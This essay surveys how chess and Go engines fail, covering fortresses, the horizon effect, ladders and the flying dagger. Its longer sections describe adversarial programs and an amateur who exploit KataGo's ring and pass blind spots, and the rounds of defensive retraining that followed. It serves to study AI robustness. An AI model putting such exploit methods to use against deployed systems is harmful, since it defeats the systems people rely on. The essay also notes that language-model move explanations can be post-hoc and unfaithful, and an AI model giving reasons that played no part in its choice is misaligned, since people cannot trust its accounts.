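The grandmasters had to infer the ideas from examples because nobody could describe the ideas to them. Since then, several groups have tried to get language models to explain engine moves, and the difficulty has been telling a real explanation from one that only sounds like chess commentary.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) treats an explanation as a comparison between two moves that identifies what becomes true after the better one but not after the other. An explanation scores well if the same idea also separates good positions from bad ones elsewhere. Suppose a language model's explanation is that a move brings a knight to the center. If the engine rates other positions with a central knight no higher than similar positions without one, the explanation describes the move but not why it is good. The researchers tested eight language models,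 including four leading commercial-grade systems, and found that their explanations often relied on such surface observations. They propose a method that first finds reusable ideas and then uses them to write the explanation.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) evaluates explanations by how useful they are. A program selects the important branches of an engine's strategy, a language model describes them in words, and the researchers measure how well a player can follow the explanation when solving puzzles.

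QUEEN, the system in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), is a language model that both chooses a move and explains it. Having one model do both doesn't guarantee that the explanation gives the real reason for the move. A model can write a sensible justification that had no part in its choice, just as a player can after a game.

An explanation can be useful without matching the engine's own calculation. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* states that its score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. This may not matter to a player who wants to win more games, but it matters more to someone who wants to predict the engine or judge when to distrust it. If an explanation attributes the engine's rating of a move to an attack on the king, but the rating depends on a distant pawn, the player will wrongly expect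 the same move in a position without the pawn.

### What a learned idea does for prediction

Someone who has studied AlphaZero's bishop detour will be less surprised the next time an engine spends an extra move to provoke a pawn advance. If the player once gave such a move a 5% chance and now gives it 40%, the surprise of seeing it falls from 4.3 bits to 1.3. The player is also less likely to dismiss the move as a mistake, and knows to check whether the pawn's advance really weakens the king.

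The effect on overall prediction is much smaller. If a concept matters in one position out of twenty, and learning it raises the player's success in those positions from 25% to 47%, the player correctly predicts only about one more move in a hundred. Even on puzzles built around ideas they had just studied, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's choices.

Part of the reason is that a player can know an idea without knowing when it works. White's queen sacrifice wins or loses depending on whether one pawn has moved one square, and the player has to calculate several moves ahead to find out. In Michie's terms, the grandmasters could understand the plan but could not reliably carry out the search that led AlphaZero to it.

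## Where have the strongest engines been wrong?

The strongest engines have gone wrong mostly in positions where each part looks ordinary but the whole behaves unusually. In chess, they have rated a side as far ahead when it could not make progress. In Go, they have misread ladders, a tactic that beginners learn early, and blundered in a corner sequence called the flying dagger. Users and developers noticed most of these faults in ordinary play, and developers have fixed some of them.

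### A fortress, square by square

A fortress is a position in which one side is far ahead but cannot break through. The Penrose Institute, a new organization for studying human consciousness through physics, publicized an extreme example in March 2017. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, and it is White's turn. The forum user zenpawn, in *Penrose Puzzle*, gives the exact position. Most of the pieces are jammed into three columns:

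| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | black pawn | | |
| **6** | black king | black pawn | white pawn |
| **5** | black queen | black rook | black pawn |
| **4** | black rook | black pawn | white pawn |
| **3** | black pawn | white pawn | |
| **2** | white pawn | | |

White's king stands in the open on e2, and Black's bishops are on e5, f4 and g3.

Only Black's three bishops can move. Black's pawns move down the table, and each has a piece directly in front of it. The queen and both rooks have no empty square next to them. The king has only one, b7, and White's pawn on c6 attacks it.

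A bishop always stays on squares of one color, and Black's three bishops are all on dark squares. White's king and pawns are all on light squares. The king can keep moving diagonally from one light square to another, and no bishop can check it, block it or capture a pawn. White can eventually claim a draw under the fifty-move rule, as long as the pawns don't move. Capturing either rook with a pawn would let the black pieces out.

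ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reports that the engine Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead and that Houdini 5 gave 24.91. By the values in beginners' books, Black's extra material is worth 29 pawns, so both engines were doing little more than counting pieces. Another user in zenpawn's thread found that the engine Komodo immediately evaluated the position as a draw if he removed two of the bishops. Three bishops can stand on the free dark squares in 2,600 ways and one bishop in only 26, so a search with one bishop soon starts repeating positions it has already examined.

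James Tagg, the institute's director, told the Telegraph that the puzzle needed far too many calculations even for today's supercomputers, according to Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020). A contributor to the forum thread *A chess problem solvable by intuition but not by computers* (2017) objected that all modern engines play the position correctly for both sides. That is plausible, because an engine playing White rates every move as losing but rates freeing Black's queen as even worse, so it moves the king and draws. The position shows that engines can evaluate badly, but it is weak evidence about the limits of computers, since a programmer could add the argument about square colors to an engine.

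### Fortresses in games between engines

A wrong evaluation does more damage when it leads an engine into a fortress. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero had a lost position against Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Leela used a transformer, a type of network in which every square can directly influence every other.

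In another game from April 2025, reported by The Spectator, Stockfish, playing White, evaluated its position as practically certain to win. Leela gave up its queen and closed every route into its position for White's queen and rooks. Stockfish moved those pieces around for another 32 moves without getting in. Stockfish still won the match, so it was evidently stronger in the other games.

Engines can misjudge even simple fortresses. An article on Lichess shows an ending in which White draws by keeping the king near a corner to stop two black pawns on the edge of the board. On the writer's computer, Stockfish found the moves leading to this position but rated it 1.7 pawns in Black's favor.

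The LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* explains why Stockfish's developers had not made fortresses a priority. They accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games between versions of Stockfish. Fortresses are rare in those games, and methods for detecting them had not added enough strength to justify the extra code. The tournament games show that Leela sometimes handles fortresses better than Stockfish, although the post claims it does not. However, a network may recognize fortresses that arise in play and still miss artificial ones.

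Stockfish's developers write that Stockfish 18, from 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better" because the search now corrects evaluations using patterns it finds along the way. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more Elo points. The problem persisted between those releases. In *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* (2026), a tester tried a composed position that White can draw. A development version from March recognized the draw only after the tester had played through to White's eighth move, and Leela only after White's tenth, although Leela had found the right first move at once.

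### The horizon effect

An engine can search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it can mistake a delayed loss for an avoided one. Suppose it searches ten moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and finds that it will lose its queen on the tenth. If it first gives a pointless check, the opponent must respond, and the queen is lost on the twelfth move instead. The search stops before then, so the engine still counts the queen and the check appears to save it. Hans Berliner, one of the masters who later failed to beat Thompson's endgame table, named this the horizon effect in 1973.

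Modern engines look further along checks and captures, so they rarely make such a crude mistake. But a defender with enough delaying moves can still hide the result from them. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tests versions of AlphaZero on difficult positions. In one of these, most engines struggle to find a checkmate because Black can postpone it in many ways, although a person can see that none of the delays helps.

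The horizon effect also makes fortresses hard for engines to judge. The fifty-move rule takes 100 single moves to produce a draw. An engine that searches 50 single moves ahead can't find the draw until the players have shuffled their pieces for about 25 moves each. A pawn move or capture then restarts the count and pushes the draw beyond the engine's search again. This must have happened at least once in Leela's drawn game, or the game could not have lasted so long.

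Engines can also miss a distant win, as in some composed problems. Leela had not solved Plaskett's puzzle after searching 60 million positions. The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created the puzzle in the 1970s. The English grandmaster James Plaskett made it famous when he showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White promotes a pawn to a queen, lets Black capture it, and then wins with a bishop and a pawn against a trapped king. Stockfish did better than Leela. Its much faster search suits a long line in which every move has to be exact, while a search guided by a network's initial move evaluations may neglect a line that begins by losing a queen.

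### Ladders

In a Go ladder, one player chases a stone diagonally across the board. The attacker threatens to capture it, the defender has only one move that might escape, and the attacker has only one reply that renews the threat. The same shape then appears one step further along. If the chase reaches the edge or one of the attacker's stones, the attacker captures all the stones being chased. If it reaches one of the defender's stones first, the defender escapes and the attacker is left with many weak stones.

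Early self-taught Go engines could not reliably read ladders, which a beginner can check by tracing the diagonal with a finger. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tested Facebook's copy of AlphaZero on 100 ladders throughout its training. The finished engine beat Leela Zero 980–18 but never fully mastered ladders. Searching four times as many lines usually reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. The researchers suspected that the network memorized particular ladders because its design made the general rule hard to learn.

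David Wu explains the difficulty in a mailing-list discussion, Yamashita's *CGOS source on github* (2021). The network has to estimate whether a ladder works before the search plays it out, and the answer can depend on one stone at the far end of the board. If the network wrongly rejects a working ladder, the search barely explores it and has little chance to correct the error. If the network wrongly accepts a failing ladder, the search may need thousands of positions to correct the error, and must do so again in every line where the ladder appears.

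When these engines searched tens of thousands of positions per move, they usually avoided losing a game to a ladder. Wu guessed that the remaining errors lowered their ratings by only 20 to 50 Elo points. When searching only a few hundred positions, an engine that played most of the game at or above the level of top professionals could still lose to a ladder, a tactic taught to beginners. In one game, Leela Zero searched 2,000 positions per move, failed to break a ladder, played it out anyway and immediately lost.

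The first AlphaGo avoided the problem because its makers gave the network information on whether each ladder worked. DeepMind dropped that help when it set out to train engines without human knowledge. Wu restored it in KataGo, which has one routine to work out ladders and another to count liberties, the empty points next to a group. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) explains that engines without this help sometimes miss the capture of a very large group on the next move.

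The fix handles ordinary ladders, but KataGo can still misread complicated ones. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021) shows a position in which a leading KataGo network chose a losing move after more than 500,000 playouts because it wrongly predicted that a ladder would work. An older KataGo network handled the same position correctly. Wu replied that the newer network had misread a deep tactic for breaking the ladder, and offered to add the position to its training.

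Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, measured how much information about ladders a network encodes before any search. They trained a standard network on human games, then fitted an extra output to predict whether the defender would escape. It was right for only 59% of ladders, in a set where half the defenders escaped, though the researchers counted uncertain answers as wrong. A network that included transformer layers got 80%.

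### The flying dagger

Self-taught engines have trouble finding the crucial move in some variations of the flying dagger, a corner sequence named after the Chinese champion Mi Yuting. Wu counted at least five or six of these "enormous blind spots" and called the flying dagger by far the most complicated of the common corner sequences. It is the "flying knife" that Shin Jin-seo prepared for his second game against KataGo in 2026.

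An engine learns from the positions it reaches in its own games. If it seldom plays the flying dagger sequence against itself, it never learns the traps, and an opponent can steer it into them. KataGo had this weakness in 2020. Leela Zero had learned part of the sequence but kept playing the same losing line. Wu saw perhaps 30% of games between some pairs of engines enter the sequence, so one engine could repeatedly start at a disadvantage that had little to do with its general strength.

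KataGo's developers addressed the problem by starting some of its training games from positions it would not have reached on its own. According to KataGo's release note *Experimental Neural Nets*, these outside positions made up 5–10% of the data. In some of them, the developers also made KataGo search an unexpected good move more thoroughly. The new networks might be slightly weaker in games against the old ones, according to the note. Stockfish's developers faced the same difficulty with fortresses, because an engine that rarely reaches a type of position gains almost nothing in test games from handling it correctly.

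By January 2021 KataGo was much less vulnerable and often won games because its opponents fell into the traps. But newly trained engines can still have the old weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program of about top-professional strength that had not trained on KataGo's extra positions. It lost to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the flying dagger, and won the rematch after Li agreed to avoid that opening. Two games are little evidence by themselves, but KataGo's analysis of the first places the serious mistakes in the corner where the flying dagger was played.

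KataGo's own fixes are still piecemeal. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions that training on particular blind spots continued through 2025.

### Adding a stone that does nothing

People noticed the faults described so far by chance. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program written to search for mistakes that even amateurs could recognize. The program took positions from recorded Go games and added one stone, or one of each color, where the additions made almost no difference.

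The researchers used KataGo with 800 simulations to decide whether an added stone was "meaningless". The stone had to lie inside territory that one side already controlled, and playing it had to give a win rate within ten percentage points of passing. An example counted as a success if the engine being tested chose a good move in the original position but, after the stone was added, chose one that lowered its win rate by at least 50 percentage points. The good move had to be good in both positions and the bad move bad in both, so that a person could compare the two.

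In one example, Black can kill a large white group by playing at the bottom of the board. The program added two stones, one in the top row and one in the bottom row. After that, KataGo with 50 simulations saved four black stones instead and let the white group live.

The researchers tested KataGo with different amounts of search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself:

| Simulations per move | Games with a mistake after one added stone | After one or two added stones |
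|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The rates count games with at least one such position, and the program could try hundreds of thousands of positions per game. The rates also fall quickly as the number of simulations increases, and 50 is far fewer than professionals use. The results therefore don't show that KataGo makes these mistakes at full strength.

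Three amateurs, ranging from intermediate to strong, checked 100 examples from all the experiments and quickly agreed that the added moves were meaningless in 90% of them. They could recognize every mistake the network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search, because search removes the most obvious mistakes.

Part of the cause was the network's heavy reliance on the latest moves, which it receives along with the board and uses to identify where the important play is. The added stones replaced the relevant moves in this history. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's outputs over two different orders of the same moves, the success rate of attacks with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%. Many of the mistakes therefore came from a misleading history rather than from a failure to evaluate the board.

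### Why people could see the mistakes

In several of these cases, people can replace a long search with a short argument. In the Penrose position, a person who notices the color of the squares the bishops stand on doesn't have to follow them for fifty moves. A ladder repeats the same shape at each step, so a player only has to see where the diagonal ends.

Wang and colleagues built a Go position that a beginner could win as Black by following one rule. Black has several separate groups and wins by connecting them all, which traps a large white group. White can cut two groups apart only by playing twice in the gap between them, so whenever White plays in a gap, Black closes it immediately, and otherwise Black connects any two groups. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games.

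KataGo probably found the right reply nearly every time, but one mistake was enough to lose. If Black needed 20 correct replies in a row, an engine with a 97.5% chance of finding each one would fail in about 40% of games. A person following the rule gets the same answer every time, whereas KataGo has to evaluate each position afresh.

Wu wrote in the forum thread *a rare katago l&d issue* (2022) that search can do surprisingly little to correct a network's wrong first judgment, whereas people adjust their judgment during a game as they read out moves. A player who sees an attack on a fortress fail in three places starts to suspect that it will fail everywhere. Engines now have limited ways to adjust their judgment during a game, such as the corrections in Stockfish 18, but these change a numerical evaluation without supplying a general reason.

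Short arguments are not always available. People have no simple rule for the flying dagger or for problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, an eighteenth-century Japanese collection of Go problems, and professionals study both with engines. In problem 120, one side has a huge chain of stones that the opponent could capture immediately, but capturing it at the wrong time loses the surrounding fight. Wu reports in *Updates and a New Run*, written for the trading firm Jane Street, that ordinary engines all failed at this problem. After a week of training on this position alone, KataGo found moves that were missing from the human analyses he had seen. Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that people then extended the analysis with KataGo's help, and that for a while they did slightly better together than either did alone.

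People can also see a fortress where there isn't one, as chess authorities did with Kling and Horwitz's position with a knight against two bishops. They believed it was a fortress because nobody had found a way through. They had no argument like the one about square colors, which covers every legal move.

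## How were amateurs able to beat superhuman Go engines?

Amateurs beat the engines by copying a strategy that a computer program had discovered. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the program's games and used the same strategy, without computer help, to win 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot.

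### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learns by playing against itself, so its opponent in training always has the same weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program that trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. The program learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A player trained this way to beat a particular opponent is called an adversarial policy.

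The attacking program also searched differently. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will choose moves much as KataGo would. The attacking program instead predicted KataGo's replies by giving the position to KataGo's own network. It could query the network but not see its weights, which is less access than anyone gets by downloading KataGo. Because it could look up KataGo's likely reply, it faced much less Vingean uncertainty than a professional does, although its predictions were imperfect because they left out KataGo's search.

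The program started with random moves, which would lose every game against a strong engine, so the researchers first matched it against an early, weaker version of KataGo. They moved on to a stronger version whenever the program was winning often enough, and later they also gave KataGo more search.

### Winning by an early pass

The first attack depended on how a game of Go ends. Play stops when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, skip this step. Every stone on the board counts as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones.

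The program secured one corner and scattered stones around the rest of the board. KataGo could have captured those stones but passed instead. The program then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost most of its territory because the stray stones were still on the board.

The program was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo lost after passing in 247 of 250 sampled games. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated an average lead of about 134 points, but it lost by an average of 86.

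Some people thought that KataGo had behaved like a sensible human who considers the game won. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned off KataGo's settings for human-style play. KataGo's network also receives the rules as an input, and it had trained under the rules used in these games at least as often as under any others. I think they are right that KataGo misplayed the game it was given.

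The critics were right to discount the result as evidence about KataGo in normal use. People often run KataGo with thousands of visits per move, but 8 were enough to cut the program's win rate to 15%, and 32 made KataGo safe from it. A version of the program that also simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until it had nothing useful left to play. The program lost all 1,600 test games against this patched version, which was about as strong as before in ordinary games. They then trained a new program to attack the patched KataGo.

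### Capturing the ring

The new program took much longer to train, using about 2,223 GPU-days. A GPU-day is one day of computing on a single V100, a chip common in data centers. The researchers estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's compute lowers the figure to about 10%.

In one game the researchers analyzed, the attacking program opened badly, so before move 10 KataGo, playing black with 1,600 visits per move, estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. On move 20 the attacking program began to form a small group in one corner that most players would consider dead. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that joined into a ring.

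On move 74 the program began to surround the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves. *Adversarial policies in Go* suggests that KataGo ignored many of these moves because it was already strong in that part of the board. The ring was now trapped between white stones on both sides, and its liberties were running out.

KataGo could easily have saved the ring. The white group inside also had few liberties, and capturing it would have given the ring room to live. The researchers think even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo missed its last chance at move 189 and could no longer recover, but the game continued for another 109 moves.

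In most of these games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until very late, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate was also too high for several moves after its mistake against Lee Sedol, but KataGo's can be wrong for much longer and by a much larger margin.

The program also makes mistakes. Pelrine examined ten games it lost and found that in four of them it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it. Some of these mistakes happened because the program modeled KataGo as playing without search and so predicted that it would fail to defend.

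### Ten million visits per move

The researchers estimate that KataGo needs about 128 visits per move to beat any human. The attack works even when KataGo searches far more than that.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacking program won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the true win rate at 10 million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

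Searching longer helps KataGo. Pelrine picked ten positions where KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the mistake that lost the game. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

But the program also learned to set deeper traps. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. Against 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers also took five positions from games the program had won against KataGo with a million visits. Given a billion visits to find the right move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

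The program is weak at Go, even though its 97% win rate against KataGo implies, by the Elo formula, a rating more than 600 points above KataGo's. When the researchers put it on KGS, an online Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ended up at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. *Human games*, a collection of game records from the project, shows Tony Wang, himself a novice, beating it by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

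KataGo beats professionals, the program beats KataGo, and novices beat the program. A single rating scale can't describe this circle of results, because it ranks each player above or below every other.

### Pelrine's games

The researchers also tested the program against two other engines without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice playing ordinary Go would almost certainly have lost every game. The program was still using KataGo's network to guess its opponent's replies, so many of those guesses must have been wrong.

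Pelrine did better because he had understood the plan. He studied the program's games beforehand and then played without computer help.

| Pelrine's opponent | Result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on KGS | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 with a handicap of 3, 5 or 9 stones | won at each handicap |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | won |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | won |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | won 6 of 9 |

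Pelrine still captured the ring in the one game he lost to JBXKata005, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones, an enormous head start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo received two stones when he beat KataGo at ordinary Go.

Pelrine's win against KataGo with 100,000 visits followed the program's plan. By move 36 he had placed the group that KataGo would surround. By move 95 he had made completing the ring KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned after move 210. Pelrine could not have predicted most of KataGo's moves, but he could still win because he knew one kind of danger that it would overlook.

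Other players soon repeated the attack. *Vision transformer*, another page from the project, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the vulnerable engines, besides the three already mentioned.

People had used KataGo since 2019 without exploiting this weakness. David Wu had noticed a related problem a couple of years before the attack. In a post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu recalls testing other engines and finding that they also struggled with groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are rare in normal games, and nobody had built a player that aimed for them.

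### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu thinks the network miscounts the ring's liberties. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighboring points on the board. Such a network could simply count a group's liberties by following the stones in every direction and adding up the liberties along the way. This count stops at the ends of a line or a branching tree, but a ring has no ends, so the count can keep going around and add the same liberties again.

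Suppose a ring has 6 liberties and the stones around it have 10. If each side races to capture the other, the ring will lose. But if the network counts the ring's liberties three times, it gets 18 and rates the ring as safe.

Wu estimates that the faulty method works for more than 99.9% of positions in ordinary games. Training therefore does little to push the network toward a more complicated method that also handles rings.

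In an interview on the All Things Go podcast, which Go Magic adapted as an article, Wu describes a similar problem with eyes, the empty points that a group encloses. A group with two real eyes is safe. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by checking who controls the points diagonally next to it, but this test can fail when the group forms a loop. A looped group can live with two eyes that both look false. This confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it after a short explanation.

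The best evidence that the ring itself causes the error comes from positions where Wang and colleagues broke the ring by swapping the colors of one or two stones. The swap didn't change which groups were alive or what the best move was, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the positions before and after it completely differently.

The researchers also compared the network's internal activations for such pairs. The differences were small until layer 26, where two or three of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels changed when KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions. This supports the idea that the network responds to the ring, but doesn't confirm that it counts liberties twice. The error may also start in an earlier layer and only become visible in layer 26.

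### Training KataGo on rings

In December 2022 Wu began having KataGo start about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. He chose the positions by hand from the attacking program's games and spent hours adding variations, such as the same ring with more or fewer liberties. As players found other rings that KataGo misjudged, he added those too, and the share of games started this way rose to a few tenths of a percent.

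The training worked against the original program, which won none of its 400 test games against the May 2023 network when KataGo used search. But after the researchers continued training the program against that network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but near the middle of a side instead of in a corner.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses. It compared each engine's results against attacks from before its latest training with its results against new attacks trained specifically to beat it.

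| Defended engine | Older attacks won | Fresh attack won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | a few percent | 59% |
| Engine with a vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The engines used 4,096 visits per move against the fresh attacks, except for the transformer, which used 65,536. Some of the older attacks faced less search, so their win rates would probably be even lower under the same conditions. The May 2023 figures come from Wang and colleagues.

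The December 2023 network was harder to attack when it searched more. The new attack's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI. But this network also had a weakness unrelated to rings.

In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo plays a pointless stone that lets the attacking program capture two stones at once. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier position. The attacking program's dead group nearby comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but worked poorly when KataGo searched much more.

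Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the win rate of the ring attack that had beaten the December network had fallen to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attack, which built a larger, elongated ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

Wang and colleagues had thought that more training of this kind might eventually make attacking KataGo take too much compute to be practical. They estimated that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network would take roughly 10,000 GPU-days. But the new attack on the May 2024 network started from the 2023 attack and needed only 293 more GPU-days of training, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped. That is hard to reconcile with a steady rise in the compute needed, although the two targets are different and luck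 plays a large part in how quickly a program finds an attack.

Pelrine also copied some of these attacks. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the large ring. The narrower ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo played without search.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attack until it could defend itself, then trained the attack to win again, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the defense stage, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attack and the rest against itself.

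By the end of this training, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on, as long as it used some search. It had also become a little weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo. But the attack trained in the last round still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The attacks all used rings, which varied in size, location and the group inside. A person who learns to defend against one of these rings can defend against all of them, but KataGo seems to have learned to defend against each variation more or less separately. The last attack won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the regular December 2023 network, although it had never played that network in training.

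The repeated training did make some attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another program against the final version of KataGo, starting from a much earlier stage of the original attack. This program won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. A third program, which passed several times at the start of its games, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both programs might have improved with more training, since the original attack had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began to beat KataGo at high visit counts.

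Finding the attacks took about 5,100 GPU-days over the nine rounds, compared with about 280 for the defenses. KataGo can therefore learn to stop a known attack with much less compute, but its developers have to find the attack first.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defense tested Wu's explanation. The engines known to fall for the attack probably all used convolutional networks. If passing information between neighboring points causes the miscount, a transformer might avoid it because it can connect distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained an engine from scratch with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at about 32,000 visits per move.

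The transformer engine misjudged rings too. The original program, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the program won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found this easier than copying any of the attacks on the December 2023 network.

The researchers built a ring position on a small 11×11 board that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly.

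Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. This transformer had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might do better, but this one failed even on a small board, where it should be easier to take in the whole position. Tseng and colleagues mention another group's network, combining convolutional and transformer layers, that handled ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

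That leaves self-play as a likely cause. Before the transformer experiment, Tony Wang had asked whether convolutional networks or AlphaZero-style training caused the weakness. He noted that some researchers consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play can leave a player exploitable. In training, KataGo always played a copy of itself, which misjudged rings in the same way. The copy rarely set up a ring and captured it, so KataGo rarely lost games because of the mistake.

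This fits the part of Wu's explanation that depends on rarity. A network of either kind may learn a shortcut that works in ordinary positions, and self-play may never produce the positions where it fails. But rarity alone doesn't explain why KataGo kept losing to new rings after training on so many others. KataGo also seems to have trouble forming a general idea of a ring from examples.

Better play may even make an engine more vulnerable. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original attack as it grew stronger. An early version of KataGo also resisted the developing attack better than later versions did. Pelrine found that this version often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the group under attack. A stronger engine wastes fewer moves on defense, so it has to judge correctly which groups are in danger.

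### KataGo's newer networks

In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Rings can differ in their liberties, their eyes and the number of other groups in the fight, and there are too many combinations to cover with examples. He expects that the network will still misjudge some large ring with the right combination of features.

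In May 2024 KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their software would have needed changes. Training has continued since then, according to the release notes for KataGo 1.16.5. The newer networks may be harder to beat, but good results against known attacks would not establish that, because the May 2024 network almost completely stopped the previous attacks and a new attack still beat it in three games out of four.

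Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, so that an engine can train on more kinds of them. Another option is to train it against a varied group of opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft II. An engine could also keep learning while someone attacks it, so that the attacker no longer has an unchanging copy to practice on. On the Go forum, luigi passed on a simpler idea, which was to also train KataGo on toroidal Go, where opposite edges of the board are joined and groups loop back on themselves much more often.

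## Do blind spots undermine confidence in a stronger player?

Blind spots undermine confidence in a stronger player when an opponent knows about them and can steer the game towards them. KataGo still wins nearly every game against everyone else. People disagree about whether an engine with such a blind spot is superhuman, and about how far the lesson applies beyond board games.

### Efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes the most ambitious form of trust in a stronger player. An agent is efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict.

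An efficient agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. The article compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares, which can be badly wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably tell in which direction.

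The same idea applies to actions. An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy serves its goals at least as well as any strategy the observer can think of. In chess, for example, an ordinary player who thinks they see a better move than a modern engine's should expect to be wrong. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* adds that people without a computer can no longer detect an engine systematically favoring some kind of move for reasons other than winning.

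Arbital limits the chess example to ordinary players, excluding a grandmaster with hours to think, and accepts that people sometimes find better moves than an engine does. These exceptions don't cover Pelrine's wins at Go, because he is an amateur and his method worked almost every time.

### What the ring attack contradicts

KataGo is inefficient in ring positions by both definitions. Its estimate of its own chances is predictably far too high, and an amateur can find a better move.

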